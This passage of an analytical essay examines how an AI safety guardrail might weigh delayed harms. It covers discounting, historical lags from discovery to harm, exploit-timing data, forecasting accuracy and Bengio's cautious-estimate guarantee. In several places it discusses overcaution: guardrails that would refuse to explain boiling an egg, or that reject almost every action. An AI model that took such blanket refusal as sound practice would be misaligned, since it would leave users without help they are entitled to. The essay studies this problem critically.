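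MacAskill and Mogensen reply that there is no good way to separate foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones. If an effect is foreseeable only when it is certain, people are allowed to endanger others recklessly. If it is foreseeable whenever its probability exceeds a fixed cut-off, the rule ignores how bad the effect would be. With a cut-off of 1%, for example, someone would be allowed to press a button with a 0.9% chance of killing one person, or even a million people.

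This objection applies to a guardrail with a single threshold. If H is "at least one person dies", the guardrail treats the two buttons the same. Designers therefore need stricter thresholds for larger harms, or a measure that counts the expected number of deaths.

Hilary Greaves defended a narrower form of cancellation in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you help an elderly person across the road, you may change who is born and so bring about some future disaster, but you are just as likely to bring one about by walking on. With no evidence either way, it is reasonable to treat the two possibilities as equally likely, so the unknown effects cancel out. This resolves the boiled egg case. It does not help people who think that causing harm is worse than preventing it is good, because on their view they shouldn't roll the enchanted dice even though the dice are as likely to prevent harm as to cause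 it.

Greaves also describes cases where cancellation fails, which she calls complex cluelessness. Mosquito nets save children from malaria and may also change the size of the population, which could be good or bad for later generations. There is evidence on both sides and no obvious way to weigh it. Bostrom gives a similar example of an information hazard. Advances in medicine or farming that reduce infant mortality could contribute to overpopulation and conflict, though he adds that this doesn't make them bad on balance.

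Suppose a region has a 10% chance of famine if the system withholds an answer about crop yields. Under one theory, the answer reduces the chance to 1%. Under another, equally plausible theory, the population grows faster than the harvest and the chance rises to 20%. The average of the two is 10.5%, which raises the log-odds of famine by only 0.05 from the 10% baseline, so a guardrail that averages over theories releases the answer.

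A guardrail that uses the cautious estimate takes the 20% figure. This adds 0.81, and with α at 0.7 the guardrail withholds the answer. The theory under which the answer prevents a famine does not change the result. Caution about uncertain theories therefore brings back the imbalance between harms and benefits that led to paralysis.

### Weighing benefits against harms

The 2026 guardrail counts a benefit in an answer's favour only if the benefit makes H less likely. If H is "someone dies of a laboratory-made virus", protection against such viruses counts, but a cure for cancer does not. This fits poorly with the system's purpose, since Bengio and colleagues hope the system will speed up research in areas such as healthcare.

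Bostrom is more willing to accept risk for the sake of knowledge. The benefits of information may be so large that society invests too little in it even after allowing for the hazards, and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. Bostrom also argues that stopping technological development altogether would amount to an existential catastrophe.

Designers could therefore subtract expected benefits from expected harms. Suppose an answer would save 5,000 lives through a better vaccine but also create a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. That risk equals ten expected deaths. Even if a death caused counts ten times as much as a death prevented, the harm comes to 100 and the benefit to 5,000, so the system should answer.

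The extra weight on harm becomes a problem if it also applies to unforeseen effects. Over several centuries, the vaccine answer might cause 1,000 road deaths and prevent another 1,000. The tenfold weight turns these into a net loss of 9,000, which outweighs the vaccine's benefit. Designers can avoid this by cancelling such effects first and then giving extra weight only to harms that the answer makes more likely.

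Weighing still allows benefits to some people to justify harm to others, as with the driver on the narrow path. MacAskill and Mogensen reject the reply that an act is acceptable if it improves some people's prospects and worsens nobody's. Their example is an ambulance whose onboard AI will run over a pedestrian if that is necessary to save a larger number of patients. Everyone in town might be safer with this ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

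The example is less troubling for a guardrail than it first appears. Ordinary ambulances also sometimes kill pedestrians, and towns still run them. The ambulance in the example seems wrong because someone built it to run people over. Releasing vaccine research that someone might misuse is closer to running an ordinary ambulance.

The practical problems are more serious. A poisoner can claim to be a toxicologist and say that an answer would save many lives. If the promised benefits were large enough, a system that only compared total benefits with total harms might release instructions for starting a pandemic. A fixed limit on the worst harms would prevent this, and the system could still weigh benefits against lesser harms.

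MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to try to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic. The long-run effects then count in favour of acting. But this permits only acts with that aim, so people would have to devote their whole lives to the long-term future. An AI whose guardrail followed this rule would answer questions about preventing pandemics but still refuse to say how long to boil an egg.

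### Harm through other people's choices

Other people drive the cars that cause many of the deaths in the paralysis argument, so some philosophers suggest that these deaths don't count as harm done by the original shopper. MacAskill and Mogensen disagree. They imagine an arms dealer who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator and knows that a competitor will make the sale otherwise. Most people think the dealer should refuse, even though the dictator would be the one choosing to kill and refusing would save nobody.

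The 2026 guardrail would give the opposite result in a similar case, because it counts no added harm when the same information is available elsewhere. Someone who believes in a duty not to take part in harm would find this too permissive.

A better reply to the paralysis argument is that changing who is born is not the same as causing what those people do. The forum post *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives the example of the author's mother's schoolteacher. The teacher's influence may have led to the author's birth, but the teacher did not cause it in the ordinary sense, whereas the parents' marriage did.

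MacAskill and Mogensen's example of a stage magician's sealed box is a challenge for this distinction. The box contains millions of mechanisms that nobody understands, but the magician says that pressing a button on top will kill a person in the front row. Anyone who presses it has killed that person, and the number of steps in between is no excuse.

A guardrail can treat both cases correctly if it counts an answer as harmful only when the answer makes some identifiable kind of harm more likely. Pressing the button greatly raises the chance that the person in the front row dies, but explaining how to boil an egg doesn't noticeably raise anyone's chance of dying in a road accident. This rule avoids paralysis without limiting how many years or human choices can separate an answer from a harm, so it is the most defensible way to count every foreseeable harm. It doesn't settle cases like the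 famine, where plausible theories conflict on whether the answer helps.

### Gradual discounting

Designers who want late harms to count for less, but don't want a deadline, can reduce the weight of harm gradually. If h(t) is the expected harm per year at t years after the answer, and δ is the discount rate, then

expected harm = ∫ h(t) × exp(−δt) dt

where the integral runs from the moment of the answer into the unlimited future. With a half-life of ten years, a harm counts half as much after ten years and a quarter as much after twenty. The corresponding δ is ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069. If the answer causes 0.002 expected deaths a year forever, the undiscounted total has no limit, but the discounted total is 0.002 / 0.069, or about 0.029 deaths.

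Discounting harms by about 7% a year gives the same total weight over time as counting them fully for 14.4 years and then ignoring them. But discounting has no cutoff, so a death on day 366 counts almost exactly as much as one on day 364. Waiting a year to poison someone reduces the weight of the death by only about 7%.

The table compares several half-lives for a constant harm of 0.002 deaths a year and for one that starts at that level but halves about every three and a half years.

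| Half-life of the discount | Weight of a harm in year 30 | Total for constant harm | Total for fading harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6% | 0.014 | 0.0059 |
| 10 years | 12.5% | 0.029 | 0.0074 |
| 50 years | 66% | 0.144 | 0.0094 |
| 100 years | 81% | 0.289 | 0.0097 |
| No discount | 100% | No limit | 0.0100 |

Raising the half-life from 5 to 100 years makes the constant harm twenty times as large but increases the fading harm by less than two-thirds. The choice of rate therefore matters most for harms that last.

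These totals are expected numbers of deaths, not probabilities, so designers would replace α with a limit on the difference between the total if the system answers and the total if it abstains.

### Uncertainty and the value of later lives

People discount the future because it is uncertain, or because they think later harm matters less. Uncertainty is a weak reason to discount a forecast that already allows for it. Suppose the Predictor gives the homeowner with the loft insulation an 8% chance of lung disease in year thirty, and this figure already reflects the chance that doctors will find a way to prevent it. A discount with a ten-year half-life reduces the 8% to 1%, and part of that reduction counts the possible medical advance a second time.

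A discount for uncertainty makes more sense when it covers something the forecast leaves out. In a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity would no longer exist. At that rate, a harm about 690 years away counts half as much as the same harm today.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to count late harm more. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in 1998 that the lowest plausible rate dominates in the distant future. Suppose designers think that half-lives of 10 and 100 years are equally reasonable. A harm in a hundred years has a weight of about 0.1% under the shorter half-life and 50% under the longer, which averages to about 25%.

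Whether a harm matters less just because it happens later is a moral question. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting for time alone "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Parfit also rejected it. If the weight given to a death halved with every ten years of delay, a billion deaths 300 years from now would count for about as much as one death today.

Some economists defend giving later harms less weight. William Nordhaus criticised Stern's discount rate as too low and used 1.5% a year in his own climate model, a rate he chose so that the model matched actual returns on investments. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999 that giving every generation equal weight would require people today to save an unreasonable share of their income, and that they may give themselves some priority.

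Both arguments concern how much people today should give up to benefit people in the future. They give much less reason to ignore a death that an answer causes. Market returns show how people exchange money now for money later. A builder who saved £1,000 by using dangerous insulation could invest the money and have far more in forty years, but could not use it to bring back a homeowner killed by the insulation.

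## How long scientific knowledge takes to cause harm

How much harm a short time window leaves out depends on how quickly harm follows knowledge. A one-year window would miss most harms if they usually take decades to appear. Nobody keeps a dated register of the harms that scientific knowledge has caused, so most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured how long discoveries take to lead to inventions and reach hospitals, and historians have traced a few discoveries to the harm they caused. Computer security is unusual because people routinely record both when a piece of knowledge became public and when someone misused it.

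### From papers to patents

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. They measured an article's distance from a patent by the fewest citations connecting the two. An article that a patent cites directly is one step away, and an article that the first one cites is two steps away. Of the articles that other researchers had cited, 80% connected to a later patent, typically two to four steps away. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents.

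A guardrail that counted every later use of an answer, however indirect, would therefore apply to most science that gets any attention, while one that counted only the first step would leave out much of it. However, citation steps are only a rough guide to causal steps, because inventors sometimes cite papers they didn't need.

These steps take years. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) found that patents cite papers on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, an average of 10.5 years after publication, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. The references that inventors supplied were 11.8 years old on average, while those that patent examiners added were 6 years old.

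Some papers take much longer to attract attention. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) examined papers that were little noticed for years before interest surged. Patents eventually cited 62 of 389 such papers in physics, between 1 and 29 years after publication and 13.7 years on average.

The two studies show opposite trends. The delay is growing for human-computer interaction, but among the neglected papers it was about five years shorter for those published in 1994 than for those published in 1980. Part of that difference may come from the method, since a paper from 1994 had fourteen fewer years to collect a late citation.

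### From the laboratory to the clinic

Medical researchers often say that evidence takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies and found that few measured the same thing. One measured the time from publication to a British clinical guideline, which ranged from 0 to 49 years, with a median of 8. Another measured the time from the underlying science to a drug on the market, which ranged from 11 to 67 years, with a mean of 28.

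One well-known source of the 17-year figure is a 2000 paper by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, who combined several studies. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) points out that the same paper also contains a more careful estimate. Across nine areas of medicine, doctors took 15.6 years after a landmark study to use its finding in half of the cases where they could. It took 6.3 years to get the evidence into reviews and textbooks, and another 9.3 to change practice. *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?* (Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody knows whether any of these estimates still holds now that doctors have the internet. It describes a study designed to find out, starting with 159 reports of trials of anaemia drugs.

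Recent measurements of the later stages are shorter. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* reports that 22 cancer treatments added to a German guideline between 2022 and 2024 took about nine years to get there from their first human trial. In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, the median time from a treatment's first animal study was 5 years to any human study and 10 years to approval. But each median includes only the treatments that reached that stage, and just 5% of treatments were approved.

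Basic research is slower and less certain. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites an earlier finding that only a quarter of prominent basic-science papers with clear medical promise had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. When a discovery did lead to a highly cited human study, the median delay was 24 years.

### Why delays to use differ from delays to harm

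The published delays for medical research probably overestimate how long deliberate misuse takes. Much of the medical delay comes from steps meant to prevent harm, such as ethical approval, trials and regulatory review, which a poisoner would skip. The medical studies also often measure when a practice becomes common, such as when half of doctors adopt it, but a death from a toxin requires only one user, who may be the fastest of thousands.

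The delay between a discovery and its use is too short a measure for slow physical harms, because the damage can begin long after the use. In 1928, chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons as a safe coolant for refrigerators. Manufacturers were selling them within a few years, and a study of delays to use would have recorded only that interval. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, 57 years after the invention.

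Public patents and journals also leave out secret work. Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. A count of public citations at the time would have shown no link between physics and a bomb.

The biggest difference for a guardrail is that its time window starts when the system answers, while these studies count from the discovery. Most questions people ask an AI concern things already in print, so much of the historical delay has already passed. Fission was discovered in 1938, about seven years before Hiroshima, but a physicist who asked about it in 1944 would have been asking only about a year before. The long delays matter most when the system itself produces a new result.

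### Fission, defoliants and number theory

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, six years and eight months after the experiment. In between, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt, physicists in Britain calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed, the US government built an industry of more than 100,000 workers to make the bomb, and President Truman approved the attack.

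Some specialists saw the danger of an atomic bomb almost at once, and Szilard had worried about it since 1933. Others doubted that a bomb was practical. Niels Bohr thought in 1939 that separating enough of the right kind of uranium would take the efforts of a whole country. He was nearly right, but the bomb was built anyway. The bombing of Hiroshima would have fallen within a ten-year window for an answer given in January 1939, but not within a five-year one.

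The American plant physiologist Arthur Galston finished a doctoral thesis in 1943 on a chemical that made soybeans flower earlier, and he noticed that higher doses made the leaves fall off. Military scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland drew on this work when they began to investigate defoliants in 1951. British forces sprayed herbicides in Malaya during the 1950s, and between 1962 and 1971 American aircraft sprayed about 19 million gallons over South Vietnam. Vietnam's government says the chemicals killed or maimed 400,000 people, a figure the US government calls unreliable.

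The weapons research came eight years after Galston's thesis, and the spraying campaign in Vietnam nineteen years after it. Military researchers, commanders and several governments made choices in between. Galston's contribution was also partial, because Agent Orange, the best known of the herbicides, was a mixture of two other compounds. A reader of the thesis in 1943 could have imagined an army stripping leaves from trees, but would have found it much harder to foresee the harm from dioxin, a toxic contaminant of one of those compounds. Galston campaigned against the spraying from 1965, and concluded in 1972 that "almost any scientific finding can be perverted or twisted".

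The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or was likely to "for many years". In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, used number theory to design an encryption method that lets strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the same method in 1977. The method relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763.

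This kind of encryption now protects bank payments and private messages. Criminals also use it to lock people's files and demand a ransom, as they did on a large scale in 2013 with a program called CryptoLocker. The harm came 250 years after Euler's theorem, 73 years after Hardy's book and 36 years after Rivest and colleagues' paper. No reader of Euler could have predicted it, but the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described this form of extortion in 1996, 17 years before CryptoLocker.

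People remember these cases because the harm was dramatic or the irony was sharp, so the cases cannot show how long the delay typically is. They do show that the delay for a single harm depends on which piece of knowledge the count starts from. The general theorem came centuries before the crime, while the description of the extortion scheme came much closer to it and included the harm itself. A guardrail would have to handle the same range, since one user may ask about a theorem and another about how to extort money with it.

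### How quickly attackers use software flaws

When someone finds a security flaw in a program, they or the program's maker usually publish an entry in a shared list called CVE so that users know to install a fix. Attackers can read the list too, and AI systems now find flaws and write attacks, so software is the best place to look for a change in how quickly knowledge leads to harm.

Estimates of how long attackers take to exploit a flaw vary widely. The shortest comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses a dataset called the Zero Day Clock, and *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, uses the firm's own catalogue. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and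 Dulaunoy, 2026) combines several catalogues with other reports of attacks.

| Source | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Mean time from fix to first attack, 2025 | −7 days |
| *Certifying Ghosts* | Median time from disclosure to attack, 2025 | 0 days |
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from disclosure to official listing, each year 2022–2026 | 2 to 5 days |
| VulnCheck | Median time from disclosure to first evidence of attack, first half of 2026 | 80 days |
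| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Median time from disclosure to recorded attack | 298 days |

A negative delay means that attacks began before the manufacturer released a fix. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the sources count different things. Lbath and colleagues include only flaws that reached the official catalogue within 90 days, so slower attacks cannot affect their median. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's figure leaves out flaws that attackers used before disclosure. Most of their dates also record when a catalogue listed the attack, which may be long after it started. The middle half of their delays ran from 28 days to 3.6 years.

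All five figures cover only flaws that someone exploited. *Certifying Ghosts* puts these at under 1% of all disclosed flaws, and falling. The figures therefore show when an attack is likely to come if one comes at all, which is what designers need to choose a window, but they don't give the probability of an attack.

In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck learned for the first time that attackers had exploited 495 particular flaws. About 23% of these had been attacked by the day they were disclosed and 70% within a year of disclosure, but for 11% the first evidence of an attack came four or more years after disclosure. A one-year window would therefore have missed about 30% of the flaws, even in a field known for speed.

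### Whether AI is shortening the delay

Mandiant's average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. Lbath and colleagues point out that this happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Their own measure shows no trend since 2022, even though the number of disclosed flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the share of flaws under attack by the day of disclosure also fell, from 29% to 23%. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

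Demonstrations have moved faster than recorded attacks. Lbath and colleagues describe how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, used published fixes to write working attacks on web browsers within hours. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, says AI will almost certainly shorten the time between disclosure and attack. Attackers may not yet use such models widely, or the catalogues may not record their use.

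Defenders use the same models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these firms mainly with Chinese technology companies, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, and the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, and doubling the disclosures would by itself halve the share. The result suggests that the extra disclosures did not lead to extra attacks, but it is weaker evidence that attacks became rarer.

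AI has had a clearer effect on discovery. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws in code of known age, serious ones at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often in mid-to-late 2026 as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the general rise in disclosures, but these flaws had gone unreported for a decade or more. The sleeping papers in physics may be similar. If a harmful use is delayed only because nobody has noticed the relevant paper, an AI that can search the whole literature could remove most of the delay.

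Other delays are harder to shorten. If AI cut the time evidence takes to reach textbooks from 6.3 years to about seven and a half months, but doctors changed their habits no faster than before, Balas and Boren's total of 15.6 years would fall only to 9.9. A factory also takes time to build, and lung disease from inhaled fibres may take decades to appear however quickly someone invented the material.

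Urgency can shorten some of these stages even without AI. In June 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Britain authorised one that December, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, because governments paid for trials and factories at the same time. The vaccine also drew on research into messenger RNA from 2005 and earlier, so the delay was short only when counted from the genome. The atomic bomb also quickly followed the discovery of fission, because a government at war was willing to pay almost anything for it. Averages from peacetime science may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a determined, well-funded group can cause harm.

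### What different windows would catch

Suppose that some harms are fast, like attacks on software, and others slow, like those from basic research or new materials. For the fast harms, assume that half occur within six months, half of the rest in the next six months, and so on. For the slow ones, assume the same pattern with a period of fifteen years. If m is this period, the share of harms that occur within a window of T years is

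share = 1 − 2^(−T/m)

| Time window | Fast harms (half within 6 months) | Slow harms (half within 15 years) | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| 5 years | 99.9% | 21% | 60% |
| 20 years | Practically 100% | 60% | 80% |

To catch 90% of the harms, designers would need to look ahead about 20 months for the fast ones and 50 years for the slow ones. The fast column probably understates late harms. It implies that only 0.4% come after four years, while VulnCheck's figure for software flaws was 11%.

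The table counts all harms equally, whatever their size. If the slow harms are rarer but kill more people, as with a gas that damages the atmosphere, the one-year window misses more of the harm than the equal mix suggests.

A twenty-year window for every harm, based on an average historical delay such as 17 years, would be too short for slow harms and longer than necessary for fast ones. It would miss 40% of the slow harms in the table, as well as the homeowner who develops lung disease in year thirty. For fast harms, the extra years of background hazard can lead a guardrail that measures added log-odds to release a dangerous answer. Suppose an answer about a software flaw adds a 2% chance of an attack within a month to a background hazard of 0.01 a year. The answer adds 1.1 to the log-odds with a one-year window but only 0.1 with a twenty-year one, so a guardrail with α at 0.7 would withhold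 it only with the shorter window.

If AI speeds up research but not the later stages, the gap between fields will widen. Cutting the typical delay in slow fields from fifteen years to ten would raise the share of harms that appear within a five-year window only from 21% to 29%. Designers could update the window for software every few months as new attack data come in, but they could not do this for slow harms. If knowledge published in 2026 typically takes fifteen years to cause harm, most of the harms will appear after 2040, and until then the data will include only the unusually quick ones.

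## How far ahead harm can be predicted

To count lung disease that occurs thirty years after an answer, a guardrail needs a forecast that far ahead. Such a forecast is informative only if it tends to be higher for answers that will cause harm than for answers that won't. If it is the same for both, it only restates the forecaster's initial assumption.

Few forecasts this long can be checked. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, looked at old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to judge true or false. Others are hard to check because nobody reliably measures the quantity they predicted any more.

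### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best evidence comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change. Once the 25 years had passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

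They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For comparison, they scored a forecast that gave every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened (the base rate). This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in advance.

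| Horizon | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecas(ts) of both border changes and the spread of nuclear weapons had larger errors the further ahead they looked, and the errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was still half that of forecasts using only the base rate. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest. Forecasts of border changes 25 years ahead were barely better than the base rate, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

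A forecast 25 years ahead can therefore be quite informative, at least on some subjects. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the nuclear result depends on just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear forecasts did better because people understand bomb engineering better than border politics. If so, slow physical harms like lung disease may be easier for a guardrail to predict than harms that depend on many people's decisions.

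The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Horizon | Specialists' average | Others' average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The two groups gave different forecasts for the next decade but nearly the same forecast for the next century. The specialists' 40% for the century is what their 5% for the decade implies if the risk per decade stays constant, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 40%. They may have had reasons to expect a constant risk, but their century forecast shows no sign of knowledge beyond what went into the ten-year one.

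Forecasts also followed people's existing opinions more closely as the horizon grew. Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher estimates of the risk. This correlation rose from 0.55 for the ten-year estimates to 0.77 for the hundred-year ones, so opinions about deterrence accounted for about 30% of the variation at ten years and 59% at a hundred. Part of the increase may come from the answer scale, which allowed only multiples of 10% and so hid small differences between low estimates.

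### What AI forecasters have shown

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people over short periods. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result.

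*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers a separate contest with fresh human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

These tests cover short horizons. A system can enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submitting its forecasts, and Good Judgment describes all the questions in the professionals' contest as short-term. *Hindcast* (2026) tests forecasts from the day before a betting market closes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) includes forecasts from the last three hours before an event is settled, and finds that accuracy generally improves as settlement approaches.

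Today's AI systems haven't existed long enough to have a record of forecasting decades ahead. Researchers can test them on questions whose outcomes are already known, but the outcome may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it while searching for evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* expresses skepticism about claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on such tests.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, reduced this problem by giving models historical numbers without saying what the numbers measured. In one test, 29 models received data from the first twelve weeks of 1,339 American measles seasons before the vaccine and predicted later case counts, giving a range of values rather than the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones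 twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

The more capable models detected the accelerating growth and raised their high-end estimates to match. When the outbreak peaked and declined, those estimates were far too high. The same thing happened in forecasts of house prices three years ahead and of hyperinflation up to four years ahead. For Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's forecast mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. When growth was linear, more capable models did better even when a crash followed.

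Scoring the same forecasts as yes-or-no predictions hid the problem. That is mildly reassuring for a guardrail whose harm event H either happens or doesn't. But designers who want the guardrail to treat a million deaths as worse than one need forecasts of how large a harm will be, and a model that predicts that every early outbreak will keep growing would withhold too many answers.

A guardrail also has to compare what would happen if the system answered with what would happen if it abstained. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved, but a new benchmark was still months away in November 2026. The institute plans to test forecasts of cause and effect in a computer strategy game,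 where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

On fast-moving subjects, experts can be badly wrong within two years. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts of AI over the previous 18 months. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected less, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to such a problem in September 2026. Alexander adds that earlier that summer, leading forecasters had given this only a 5% chance of happening within the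 year.

Some forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. But forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far, which fits Tetlock's finding that things that change slowly are easier to predict.

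The errors Todd describes mostly ran in the same direction, so averaging the predictions of more experts would not have removed them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found a similar pattern among 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. By mid-2025, both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

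These errors matter for a guardrail because delayed harm depends on what later readers can do with an answer. Suppose a user had asked in December 2024 for a way to break an encryption method, and the only obstacle was an unsolved math problem. A Predictor that made the same forecast as the surveyed researchers would have predicted that the obstacle would last for decades.

### The cautious estimate and its guarantee

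In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee for a guardrail that follows the most pessimistic theory still plausible. It works as follows:

1. Rank the theories by weight, meaning their probability given the data so far.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction γ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives. This is the cautious estimate.
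4. Reject the action if the cautious estimate exceeds the threshold.

The guarantee applies if

γ < δ × (starting weight of the true theory)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm then stays at or below the cautious estimate at all times and for every action the guardrail considers.

The proof depends on how far misleading evidence can reduce the weight given to the true theory. The chance that this weight ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most one in twenty. The true theory therefore very probably stays among the theories that the guardrail keeps. If it does, the highest estimate among them is at least as high as the true theory's.

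The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, with some weight from the start, but it does not require the data to come from a stable, repeating process. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that if the true theory is missing, the guarantee does not hold at all, even if a very similar theory is present. This condition is harder to meet over long horizons, because a theory that gives the right chance of harm in 2060 has to account correctly for inventions nobody has made yet. The proof also assumes exact weights, which a trained neural network can only approximate.

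Strong guarantees require a very small γ. If the true theory starts as one of a million equally likely theories, and the designers want 95% confidence, γ must be below 0.00000005. A theory could then be enough to block an answer even after the evidence has reduced its probability to one in twenty million.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They ask whether a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm without "massively" overestimating it, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. In their bandit experiment, the guardrail rejected almost every action when γ was small. They suggest that the system could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. This would be slow for delayed harms, since demonstrating that an answer causes no harm for thirty years would take thirty years.

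### How a longer window magnifies overcaution

Suppose two theories remain. One has a weight of 0.95 and gives a hazard rate of 0.0001 a year. The other has a weight of 0.05 and gives a hazard rate of 0.01. With γ at 0.01, the guardrail keeps both.

| Time window | Weighted average | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 0.57% | 9.5% |
| 30 years | 1.6% | 26% |
| 100 years | 4.1% | 63% |

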